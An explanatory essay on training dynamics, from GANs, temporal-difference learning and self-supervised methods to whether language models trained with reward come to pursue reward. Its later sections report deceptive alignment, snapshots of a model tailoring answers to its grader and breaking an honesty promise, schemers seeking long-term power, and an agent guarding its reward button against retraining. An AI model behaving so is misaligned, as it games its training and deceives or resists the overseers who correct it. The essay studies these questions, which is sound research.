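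These results show that GAN training need not go in circles. They give less support to the idea that it minimises a distance at every step. Near an equilibrium to which training converges, some weighted squared distance between the current parameters and their final values does shrink. But this distance involves both networks, and calculating it requires knowing where training will end. The proof also assumes that the generator can match the data exactly, so it doesn't contradict Farnia and Ozdaglar, whose examples use generators that can't.

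### Predictions that separate the two views

The views differ on what happens when the discriminator gets more training before each generator step. If a GAN works by lowering a distance, extra training should help whenever the distance has a useful slope, because it improves the estimate of that distance. If a GAN works through the interaction of two imperfect players, extra training can upset the balance between them. Fedus and colleagues found that their non-saturating GAN did worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator step, but their Wasserstein GAN made worse pictures on all three datasets when they cut its updates from five to one. The distance view therefore looks more accurate for Wasserstein GANs, whose designers chose a loss that would still work with a well-trained discriminator.

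The two views also differ on what should happen when the formula changes but the networks and step sizes stay the same. On the distance view, a different divergence should leave different errors in the generator. Nowozin and colleagues saw this with a two-parameter generator, but not with large networks on photographs, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's 29 scores were also similar. On the game view, the relative speed of the two networks should matter at least as much as the formula, as it does in Schäfer and colleagues' example.

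A more direct experiment would train large networks on artificial data whose exact distribution is known, and measure the distance after every generator step. If the distance fell at nearly every step, the distance view would be right about how training proceeds as well as where it ends. If it rose and fell while the samples improved over thousands of steps, the generator would be learning without consistently reducing that distance. Fedus and colleagues had data of this kind, but they compared where each run ended, and their generators were linear. For photographs, the true distribution is unknown, and the usual substitute measure, FID, compares only summary statistics from a classifier's internal vectors, so a falling FID doesn't show which distance, if any, the updates are lowering.

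## Other training methods that follow no single loss

A GAN fails the symmetry test because its two networks have opposed losses. A single network can also fail it if it learns from targets that it computes itself. Designers of such methods write an ordinary squared error between a prediction and a target, then add a stop-gradient, which makes the training code treat the target as a fixed number when it computes the slopes. The target still depends on the parameters and changes from step to step, but the updates don't account for this.

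### Temporal-difference learning

An agent in a game often needs to estimate the value V(s) of its current state s. This value is the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, such as 0.9, for each further step into the future. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the estimate after every move, instead of waiting until the game ends to add up the rewards. The target for V(s) is r + γV(s′), where r is the reward for the move and s′ is the next state.

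Suppose V(s) is 2, the reward is 1 and V(s′) is 3. The target is 3.7, so the error is 1.7, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises V(s) to 2.17. V(s′) stays at 3. Gradient descent on half the squared error would also lower V(s′) to 2.847, because that reduces the error too. But the agent hasn't yet seen what follows s′, so there is no reason yet to lower V(s′). Leaving out this part of the gradient also avoids the double sampling problem, as *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) notes. An unbiased estimate of the full gradient needs two independent samples of the next state, and an agent usually sees only one.

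Researchers call such an update a semi-gradient. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Barnard showed in 1993 that such methods are not true gradient descent. For example, suppose a game always moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state. The update for V(A) depends on V(B), but the update for V(B) depends on V(C) and not on V(A). The Jacobian of the updates is therefore not symmetric, so no function has these updates as its gradient.

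*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) reports that TD updates do follow a gradient whenever the process is reversible, meaning that it has the same statistics when run backwards. For example, if the game moves from each state to either of the others with equal probability, V(A) depends on V(B) as much as V(B) depends on V(A). The paper also explains why TD learning often works without a loss. If the estimates are linear in the parameters and the agent learns from its own behaviour, the average update is the sum of a downhill step on a certain quadratic function and a rotating part, much like the updates in a game that spirals in to its equilibrium.

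Outside these conditions, TD learning can diverge. Suppose one parameter w determines two estimates, V(s) = w and V(s′) = 2w, all rewards are zero, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent trains only on the move from s to s′. The correct value of w is 0. But the target for V(s) is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is further from zero than w is, so each step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies w by 1.08. Gradient descent on the full squared error, (0.8w)², would shrink w.

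Other methods avoid the problem by starting from an explicit objective. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) describes several that minimise the projected Bellman error, which is the part of the mismatch between the estimates and their targets that the model could represent. The theory for neural networks trained with ordinary TD is still incomplete. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) claims the first guarantee that the final parameters converge for very wide two-layer networks with noise added to the updates.

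*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* describes each TD step as descent on a loss whose target uses the current parameters. After the step, a new loss with a new target replaces it. This describes every step correctly, but it doesn't provide a quantity that falls over the whole run, as the growing w shows.

### A network that predicts a slow copy of itself

BYOL, the image method mentioned earlier, also learns from targets it computes itself. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. Like contrastive learning, it starts from two altered copies of a photograph. The main network turns one copy into a vector, and a small extra network, the predictor, uses that vector to predict what a second network computes from the other copy. The second network, called the target network, has weights ξ that trail behind the main network's weights θ:

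ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ.

With τ at 0.996, the target network moves 0.4% of the way towards the main network at each step. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target network's vector, with both scaled to length 1.

This loss reaches its minimum of zero if both networks output the same vector for every picture, but such vectors are useless. Contrastive learning rules this out because its loss also requires the network to tell different photographs apart. BYOL's loss has no such term, yet its networks don't learn to give every picture the same vector. In one set of experiments, a linear classifier on BYOL's vectors correctly classified 72.5% of ImageNet test pictures. When the target network copied the main one immediately, accuracy was 0.3%, and without the predictor it was 0.2%.

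Grill and colleagues conjecture that BYOL's joint updates to θ and ξ don't descend any loss, and they compare this with GANs. The symmetry test supports their conjecture. The target network's update changes with the main network's weights at a constant rate, 1 − τ, while the rate at which the main network's update changes with the target weights depends on the pictures and on both sets of weights. The two rates could match only by coincidence. But BYOL is only partly like a GAN, because its networks don't have opposing losses. The target network has no loss of its own, and its weights just follow the main network's.

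*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2021) found that the lag isn't essential. Its method uses the current network for the target, and it works as long as the stop-gradient is kept. Without the stop-gradient, training descends the written loss and the network collapses. This is a problem for the view that training optimises the written loss, because the method is useful only if training fails to find the minimum.

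*LeJEPA*, by Balestriero and LeCun (2025), tries to replace these devices with a loss that training can simply minimise. One term penalises errors in predicting the vectors of different views of a picture from each other. The other penalises any difference between the distribution of all the pictures' vectors and a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Measuring that difference directly would be difficult in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the method projects the vectors onto random lines and compares the distribution along each line with a one-dimensional bell curve. A network that gives every picture the same vector has a high loss, so the designers need neither a slow copy nor a stop-gradient.

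A large LeJEPA model reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier, so a method with a loss can learn good representations. Balestriero and LeCun justify the bell curve by proving that, under their assumptions, it minimises the expected error on tasks the designers don't know in advance. The method therefore has a clear effective objective. Whether the vectors suit a particular task still depends on those assumptions, as with other unsupervised losses.

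### Drifting models

In *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the stop-gradient to image generation. Their generator, like a GAN's, turns random numbers into a picture in one pass, but there is no discriminator. Instead, they choose a rule, called the drift field, for how each generated sample should move, and train the generator to produce the moved samples.

The field pulls each generated sample towards nearby real data and pushes it away from other nearby generated samples. Nearness comes from a kernel, a function that falls with distance, here k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖/τ), where τ sets the range. For a sample at x, the field is

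V(x) = (weighted mean of real data) − (weighted mean of generated samples),

and each point's weight is its kernel value divided by the sum of the kernel values in its group. If the two distributions are the same, the two means are equal and V is zero everywhere.

Suppose the real data are at 0 and 4 on a line, the generated samples are at 1 and 2, and τ = 1. For the sample at 1, the weighted mean of the data is 0.48 and that of the generated samples is 1.27, so V is −0.79 and the sample should move to 0.21. For the sample at 2, the means are 2 and 1.73, so it should move to 2.27. The samples move apart, each toward a different data point. This is why Deng and colleagues expect the method to resist mode collapse, and in their two-dimensional examples the generator did recover after starting with all its samples on one of two clusters.

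If f(z) is the generator's output for random numbers z, the written loss is the average of

‖f(z) − stopgrad( f(z) + V(f(z)) )‖².

Its value is the average of ‖V‖², but its gradient is not the gradient of that average, because V also depends on where all the generated samples are. *A Unified View of Score-Based and Drifting Models* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls this gradient a semi-gradient, the term used for TD learning. Minimising ‖V‖² directly would be risky. *On the Wasserstein Gradient Flow Interpretation of Drifting Models* (Gretton, Wenliang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a generator could make V small without matching the data, for instance by bunching its samples so that the pull and the push cancel.

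On ImageNet pictures, the largest model reached an FID of 1.54 with a single pass of its network, which Deng and colleagues report as the best result for a one-step method. The method depends on the balance between pull and push. In a smaller model, strengthening the pull by half worsened the FID from 8.46 to 41.05, and removing the push worsened it to 177.14. The method also relies on a separate network, trained beforehand and frozen, to turn pictures into vectors before measuring distances. Without it, the team couldn't get drifting to work on ImageNet.

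### Whether drifting has a hidden loss

A field can be the gradient of some function even if nobody derived it from one. In April 2026, Franz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting Fields are not Conservative*, proved that the drift field usually isn't, even if the two distributions are held fixed. (On a line, as in the example above, every smooth field is a gradient, so the problem begins in two dimensions.)

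The cause is the division that turns kernel values into weights. The pull towards the data can be written as

E[k(x, y)(y − x)] / Z(x), with Z(x) = E[k(x, y)],

where E is an average over data points y. If the kernel depends only on distance, the numerator is the gradient of another average, S(x) = E[k♯(x, y)]. The function k♯, which Franz and colleagues call the sharp kernel, is the one whose slope in x is k(x, y)(y − x). So the pull is ∇S/Z, a gradient divided by a quantity that varies from place to place. Such a ratio is in general not a gradient.

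For a Gaussian kernel, e^(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), k♯ is σ² times k. Then S = σ²Z, and the pull is σ²∇ln Z, which is a gradient. Franz and colleagues prove that the Gaussian is the only distance-based kernel with this property. For the kernel that Deng and colleagues use, k♯ is τ(‖x − y‖ + τ) times k, so the ratio of k♯ to k changes with distance.

The remedy is to divide by S instead of Z. The pull becomes ∇ln S, and with the same change to the push, the whole field is the downhill direction of

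ln( S_generated(x) / S_data(x) ).

The average of this quantity over generated samples is an ordinary scalar loss that designers can train on without constructing a drift field. This loss resembles the KL divergence between smoothed versions of the two distributions.

Franz and colleagues conclude that good pictures don't require a field without a loss. Their results mostly support this, though less cleanly than their summary suggests. The table gives FID for the original code, for a corrected version that computes the published formula (the original code divides by a different quantity), and for the new loss:

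| Dataset and kernel | Original code | Published formula | New scalar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, Gaussian | 37.62 | – | 7.21 |
| Handwritten digits, Laplace | 45.02 | 10.95 | 29.12 |
| Clothing, Gaussian | 64.87 | – | 30.57 |
| Clothing, Laplace | 75.69 | 48.65 | 54.57 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 8.67 | – | 9.35 |

The scalar loss with a Gaussian kernel did best on both small datasets. But with Deng and colleagues' Laplace kernel, the published field, which is not a gradient, did better than the scalar loss on both. On ImageNet, the original was slightly ahead, but the figures come from single runs.

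The difference might be small when there are many dimensions. Lai and colleagues prove that the Laplace field gets close to a multiple of a gradient field as the number of dimensions grows, with an error in direction that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over that number. The vectors used for ImageNet have hundreds of dimensions.

Even with the corrected field, drifting has no single fixed loss. S_generated depends on the current samples, so the loss landscape changes after each step, and Franz and colleagues describe training as descent on a smoothly changing sequence of landscapes. The symmetry test fails when we apply it to the positions of all the samples together. If a sample's only close neighbour sits in a crowd, moving the neighbour affects the sample strongly, but moving the sample hardly affects the neighbour, because the crowd dominates the neighbour's weighted mean.

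Gretton and colleagues favour a different reading, based on Wasserstein gradient flows. Such a flow starts from a number F(q) that measures how far the generated distribution q is from the data, and moves each sample in the direction that lowers F fastest, given that moving probability further costs more. If F is KL(q‖p), a sample at x moves with velocity

∇ln p(x) − ∇ln q(x).

Nobody knows p or q exactly, but replacing both with Gaussian-smoothed estimates gives the simple version of drifting, up to a constant. On this reading, drifting searches directly for the point where the flow stops, rather than following the flow. Gretton and colleagues show that the true flow for the KL divergence between the smoothed distributions needs a further round of smoothing, contrary to an earlier paper's claim that the Gaussian drift field is exactly that flow.

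They also prove that a stop-gradient doesn't rule out an effective objective. If V is the exact velocity of the flow for some F, a step on the stop-gradient loss is the same as a gradient step on F(q), apart from a constant factor. So two programs with the same line of code for the loss can differ in whether they have an effective objective, depending on the field V the designers chose.

Unlike the simple version, Deng and colleagues' algorithm also normalises the weights across generated samples. Gretton and colleagues analysed a close variant. Even with a Gaussian kernel, its field is a gradient multiplied by a factor that varies with position, so it isn't the gradient flow of any F except in implausible cases. It resembles the flow for the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance, but unlike that flow it can't carry samples a long way. For example, suppose half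 the data are at −2 and half at 2, while the generator puts 20% of its samples at −2 and 80% at 2. The true Wasserstein flow moves the samples at 2 leftwards with an average velocity of 1.5. With a kernel e^(−‖x − y‖²), the simple KL version moves them at about 0.0000003, and the variant is about as slow.

In experiments on five two-dimensional datasets, though, Gretton and colleagues found that drifting rules with and without an underlying F reached similar quality after tuning. *Finite-Particle Convergence Rates for Conservative and Non-Conservative Drifting Models* (2026) treats the two kinds of field as separate methods. In practice, an explicit F helps designers choose a field. *One-Step Generation via Riemannian Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) notes that the drifting recipe covers how to train a generator on a given field but not which field to choose, whereas a gradient flow derives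 the field from F.

### The stages of language-model training

Companies train language models in stages, and each stage on its own is closer to a spam filter than to a GAN. The first stage is next-token prediction on a huge collection of text, and it produces a base model. The second continues with the same loss on examples of good answers, many of them written by people, so the model learns by imitation. The third is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, something scores them, and the updates raise

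J = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before this stage. The constant β sets how heavily the formula penalises π for differing from π₀. For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from a program that checks the answer. For qualities such as helpfulness, it often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Some developers reduce the penalty or leave it out.

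If r is fixed, J is a function of the parameters, and this stage has an objective in the ordinary sense. It is also a divergence in disguise. Define a target distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into J gives β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), and the first term doesn't depend on π. So raising J means lowering the KL divergence from π*. Suppose π₀ gives a curt answer a probability of 0.9 and a helpful one 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, the target gives the helpful answer a probability of 0.45. If β is 0.1, it gives 0.9996.

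The sequence of training stages does not descend any one function. At the same parameter setting, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning would generally move the parameters in different directions, but a single function has only one direction of steepest descent at each point. A later stage can also undo progress on an earlier loss. Suppose that on the web, a certain question is followed by an answer 40% of the time and by another question 60% of the time. The best base model has a loss of 0.673 on this choice. If imitation training then raises the probability of an answer to 0.99, the loss on the same choice in web text rises to 2.77.

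Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, their paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at several standard language tests. They reduced this decline by adding next-token prediction on the original text to the third stage's updates, so that stage also trained the model partly on the first loss.

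The losses used in earlier stages still matter in the last one, because J includes π₀, which those stages produced. If π₀ gives an answer zero probability, π* does too, whatever the answer's reward. Training also stops well before the optimum, so the result depends on where it started.

### The reward model and the discriminator

A reward model resembles a GAN's discriminator. Both are networks that learn to classify, and both then score what another network produces. The usual loss for a reward model, given a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, is −ln σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the network's score and σ is the sigmoid. Huang and colleagues' GAN uses the same formula in its paired comparison, with a real picture as a and a generated one as b.

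Freezing the scorer has similar effects. When Farnia and Ozdaglar froze a discriminator and kept training the generator, the generator's loss fell while the pictures got much worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. In both cases, training produced outputs that the frozen network scored too highly. The penalty in J limits this by keeping the model near π₀, where answers resemble those the reward model was trained on.

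Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the current model's answers and retrain the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did to some extent. Training then alternates between the two networks, and each one's updates depend on the other, similar to a GAN. J is therefore no longer a fixed function.

The comparison fails because the discriminator and the reward model learn different things. A perfect discriminator's output depends on the generator, and it approaches one half everywhere as the generator improves, which leaves the generator with nothing to gain. A perfect reward model's scores depend only on what people prefer, so a given answer gets the same score however the language model changes. Because the reward model gives better answers higher scores however good they get, only the penalty or the end of training stops the language model from changing further.

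The reasons for retraining therefore differ: a discriminator has to be retrained because the right answer has changed, and a reward model because it was inaccurate on responses it had rarely seen. If the reward model were accurate everywhere, retraining would not change it, and the third stage would be ordinary optimisation of J. A discriminator's loss also falls when the generator's samples are easy to spot, but poor performance by the language model does not lower the reward model's loss.

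This assumes that people's preferences don't change during training. Raters might first reward a confident tone, then learn to distrust it after reading thousands of confident mistakes. Their standard would then be changing in response to the model's behaviour, and retraining the reward model would be more like retraining a discriminator.

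## Whether a trained model pursues its reward or was only shaped by it

The last stage of language-model training raises the model's average reward, but the update rule uses the reward only to set how much the weights change. The update rule alone therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the finished model is trying to get reward.

### How reward enters the update

Without its KL penalty, the objective J given earlier is just the average reward, Σ π(y)r(y), summed over the possible answers y. Only π depends on the parameters θ, so the gradient is Σ r(y)∇π(y). Since ∇π is π∇ln π, this equals

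∇J = E[ r(y) ∇ln π(y) ],

where E is an average over answers the model itself writes. A training program can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling. It has the model write an answer, scores the answer, and changes the parameters by

θ ← θ + η r(y) ∇ln π(y),

where η is the learning rate. This method is called REINFORCE. For a robot that takes many actions in a row, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds up the gradients of the actions' log-probabilities and weights them by the total reward for the run. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the algorithms that popularised this stage for language models, such as PPO and GRPO, belong to the same policy-gradient family. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses actions.)

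Suppose a robot picks up a can with probability p = σ(w), and w starts at 0, so p is 0.5. If it picks up the can, the slope of ln p with respect to w is 1 − p, or 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 raises w to 0.05 and p to 0.512. A reward of 10 would raise w to 0.5 and p to 0.622. The reward multiplies the change in w but does not appear in σ(w). The robot therefore needs no reward sensor, and it will pick up cans just as often if its engineers delete the reward function after training.

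A high reward doesn't have to strengthen anything. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 5 whether or not it picks up the can. At p = 0.5, picking it up raises w by 0.25 and leaving it lowers w by 0.25. The two are equally likely, so w stays the same on average.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not generally optimise reward. He counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He expected reinforcement learning to rarely produce agents motivated mainly by reward, and he later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world.

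Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations running in the robot at that moment probably concern rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens those. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out that the button causes the updates. Turner thinks it still has no reason to press the button, because its decisions come from computations about rubbish, and pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of collecting rubbish. It might want to control the button so that nobody could retrain it, but it would do this to protect its interest in rubbish.

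Textbooks contain proofs that some reinforcement learning algorithms end up with the policy that gets the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs require conditions, such as thorough exploration, that real agents don't meet. A real agent that tried every available action would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, everyone would eventually cross the world to find cocaine because its reward is so high.

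Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for caring about reward. This is a reply to the objection that selecting for high reward should produce agents that care about it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours seeking reward, the goal or red things. Evolution likewise selected for spreading genes, but most people don't have that as their main aim.

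The point about deleting the reward function shows only that the model doesn't consult the function. The model could still have a goal that concerns reward. An athlete who trains to win a medal will keep training if the organisers have secretly cancelled the medals. Similarly, a model could act on a belief that something is scoring it when nothing is.

Turner's conclusion therefore depends on his further claim about which thoughts are present when the reward arrives. He has partly withdrawn that claim for language models. In 2025 he added that he had not realised in 2022 that pretraining would make thoughts about reward possible early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback might well reinforce them. Unlike a robot trained from scratch, a base model has learned about graders and reward functions from text before it receives its first reward.

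### Whether a loss has to express what designers want

Turner also rejects a common approach to making AI safe, which is to write a loss that captures what we want and then train an AI to care only about that loss. Suppose we want diamonds, and we grade each plan by how many diamonds a simulated expert expects it to produce. An AI that cares about the grade, unlike one that cares about diamonds, has a reason to look for plans that fool the expert. A capable one will probably find some, because there are so many possible plans. In Turner's view, the approach gives the AI a motive to exploit the loss and then requires a loss that the AI can't exploit.

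He would judge a loss by the model it produces. Similarly, a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't ultimately want lifted paws, but rewarding them is a good way to teach the dog to stand.

Some critics accept this description of training but find it less encouraging than Turner does. If the loss doesn't determine the model's goal, developers have less control over the result. Errors in the reward also still matter, because if the grader sometimes mistakes cubic zirconia for diamond, the updates will strengthen whatever led the model to produce cubic zirconia. So on Turner's account, the loss doesn't have to be right in every conceivable situation, but the rewards given in training still have to teach the right thing. He regards predicting which rewards will produce which motives as the central unsolved problem.

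### Models that search by a criterion of their own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through options, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score highly on a criterion represented inside the system. Gradient descent meets this definition, but an image classifier generally doesn't.

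Training could also produce a network that carries out such a search when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimiser. They call the criterion it searches by its mesa-objective, and the criterion used in training the base objective. A mesa-objective is one kind of goal a model can have, which the model pursues by explicit search. Nobody writes the mesa-objective down, so it can differ from the base objective.

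Search might arise because it saves training effort. Let P be the total training effort and N the number of situations the model faces, each needing its own policy. Let x be the effort the trained model puts into searching each time it runs, and f(x) the training effort needed to build a search of that strength. The rest of the training effort is divided among the situations, so the total effort that goes into each is

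(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose the total training effort P is 100 units, and a search that adds x units of effort in each situation at run time takes f(x) = x² units to build, with the rest split evenly between situations. With one situation, the best x is 0.5, and the total is 100.25, hardly better than the 100 available without any search. With ten situations, the best x is 5, and each situation gets 12.5 instead of 10. With 20 or more, the best choice is to put all the training effort into building the search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes that effort in training and effort at run time add up. They also note that a general rule for solving mazes can take less space to store than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a preference for simple solutions could favour search as well.

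Other considerations make training less likely to produce a model that searches. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may be useless. A model that has to answer quickly also does better with rules worked out in advance. But memory makes search easier because the model can store intermediate results, as language models now do when they write out long reasoning before they answer. Hubinger and colleagues add that it is unclear whether search is necessary for a coherent goal, or enough to produce one.

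Good training scores don't reveal which goal a model is pursuing, because the updates depend on what the model does. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. A model whose goal is to press the button will behave identically to one whose goal is to light the lamp. An observer could infer from the delay before each reward that the reward depends on the lamp. But both models get the same reward, so their scores provide no basis for training to favour either one.

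A model might also score well because it understands training. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, a robot is rewarded for going to corner A but wants to reach corner B. It knows that it faces two rounds of training and then three of deployment, and that going to B during training will lead to updates that make A its goal. If it goes to B in the first round, it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and presented it as a theoretical possibility. It requires a goal that extends beyond the current update, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of retraining will end.

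Designers can write the search procedure themselves instead of leaving training to produce one. A network learns to predict the reward, and a hand-written program picks the actions with the highest predicted reward. Such a system pursues reward, or at least its prediction of reward, and Turner's argument doesn't cover it. The prediction may be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that a model's goal can differ from its training criterion, but he doesn't think the aim should be to make the two match. He points out that people care about their families and their dogs, and that the brain's reward circuits helped form these values without becoming what people value most.

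### The case that capable models will seek reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents the opposing argument, which starts from models that know what training is. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its answers, and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Under this definition, a model that reliably earns reward out of habit is not reward-seeking.

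A habit such as "add more comments to the code" earns reward on some tasks, but working out what the grader checks can help on nearly all of them. Developers usually deal with an unwanted goal by adding tasks on which it leads to low reward. For example, a model that seeks red objects will fail on tasks that reward finding blue ones. This doesn't work on a competent reward-seeker, which will try to get reward on the new tasks too. Turner is right that training selects for everything that accompanies reward, but in varied training most of those things eventually stop accompanying it.

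When the grader is accurate, a model that does what the developers intend earns reward on every task. When the grader is wrong, that model earns less reward than one that seeks reward. How strongly training favours reward-seeking therefore depends partly on how often the grader is wrong.

The report also describes signs that current models think about their graders. Early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their answers to match. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. These observations answer one of Turner's original questions, which was why an agent would think about reward early enough for training to reinforce those thoughts.

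### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may think about a grader without the thought affecting its answer. To test whether it does, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy of a model was trained on documents describing a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer for-loops. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If the first used more comprehensions than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

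The two preferences must conflict to rule out the possibility that a model inferred one authority's preference from the other's. In an earlier version of the test, each model read about only one authority. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. The team checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

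They then applied it to snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later snapshots followed the grader more often when it conflicted with other authorities, on average across 14 coding evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

A further test required the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a task:

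| Snapshot | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any of the documents. The fall to 9% was the larger change, and it suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

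This is good evidence against the idea that training leaves a model with only fixed habits, since such habits wouldn't change with the model's beliefs about a grader. It is weaker evidence that reward is the model's main goal. The method measures how much those beliefs influence behaviour on the tasks tested, mostly coding, but doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The invented documents may also have favoured one authority in ways the team didn't notice. Because these snapshots had no safety training, the percentages don't apply to the model OpenAI released.

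### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 as a way to compare such explanations. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences what it does. If a pattern leads to actions that earn reward, the updates tend to strengthen it, and it has more influence on the AI that the company deploys. A causal graph sets out the steps, which in simplified form are:

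action → task result → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power.

Three kinds of motivation can equally well lead a model to choose the actions in training that do most to secure the motivation's own influence in deployment.

A fitness-seeker aims at influence in deployment or at something just before it in the graph, such as reward. A schemer aims at something further along, such as long-term power, and seeks influence in deployment as a means to it. The third kind, a kludge, has a collection of narrower aims that together produce the most strongly selected behaviour. These aims, such as making tests pass or flattering the user, usually lie earlier in the graph. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot is closest to a kludge, although he doesn't assume that its behaviour earns the most reward possible.

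If there is a single best way to behave in training, all three kinds will behave that way, so selection on behaviour can't distinguish between them. The outcome then depends on priors, the model's term for reasons why training might reach one motivation more easily than another. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up to the model, discusses two. Simplicity favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because a single goal that applies to every task gets reinforcement from every task. The other prior favours fitness-seekers over schemers, because a schemer has to keep checking whether earning reward still serves its long-term goal. During training it always does, so the part of the computation that handles the opposite case never runs and may disappear, leaving an AI that simply seeks reward.

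These priors are informal, and nobody has measured how strong they are. The conclusion also weakens if training stops well short of the best possible behaviour, because then the three kinds don't have to act alike. Still, the model explains how someone can accept everything Turner says about the update rule and expect a reward-seeker. The rule strengthens patterns that lead to reward, and a pattern that aims at reward will often do so.

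### Later refinements

Redwood Research argues that reward is only one of several things a fitness-seeker might want. In basic policy-gradient training, an action at step t gets reinforcement in proportion to its return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where each r is a reward and γ discounts later ones. An AI might therefore care about the return on its current action instead of the reward for the whole episode. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, which makes the two the same, so training can't tell them apart. They separate if, for example, developers add a score for each action. An AI that cares only about its current action might also be less dangerous, because it could hardly take over the world in one action.

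Another kind of fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment and will give up reward to get it. Quirks of training could favour this. PPO limits how much one update can change an action's probability, so beyond some point a higher return has no further effect. Suppose any return above 5 has the same effect as 5. An AI that wants the highest average return would choose a 10% chance of 100 over a guaranteed 5, because the gamble averages 10. An influence-seeker would take the guaranteed 5, because it strengthens the pattern behind the choice every time, while the gamble does so only one time in ten.

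Developers might also produce AIs that seek influence by accident. An AI that openly grabs reward is fairly easy to notice, and if developers keep training against the motivations they notice, the ones that remain may be the ones they don't notice.

A second refinement asks how fast reward-seeking would grow compared with ordinary skill. Suppose an AI reasons about the grader on a fraction p of its attempts at a task. Its average reward is s when it does and l when it doesn't, so overall it gets

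ps + (1 − p)l.

Suppose an AI thinks about the grader with probability p = σ(a), and its average reward is s when it does and l = σ(b) when it uses only its ordinary skill. The slope of expected reward is p(1 − p)(s − l) for a and (1 − p)l(1 − l) for b. With p = 0.001, s = 0.8 and l = 0.5, these slopes are about 0.0003 and 0.25. On a single task, the ordinary skill therefore improves about 800 times faster at first, and it may remove the advantage of thinking about the grader before the AI starts doing so often.

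Suppose instead that there are 1,000 such tasks, and that reasoning about the grader carries over between all of them while ordinary skills don't carry over. The slopes for *a* add up to 0.3, while the slope for each ordinary skill stays at 0.25, so reward-seeking has a real chance of taking hold. With a smaller starting *p*, this would take more tasks.

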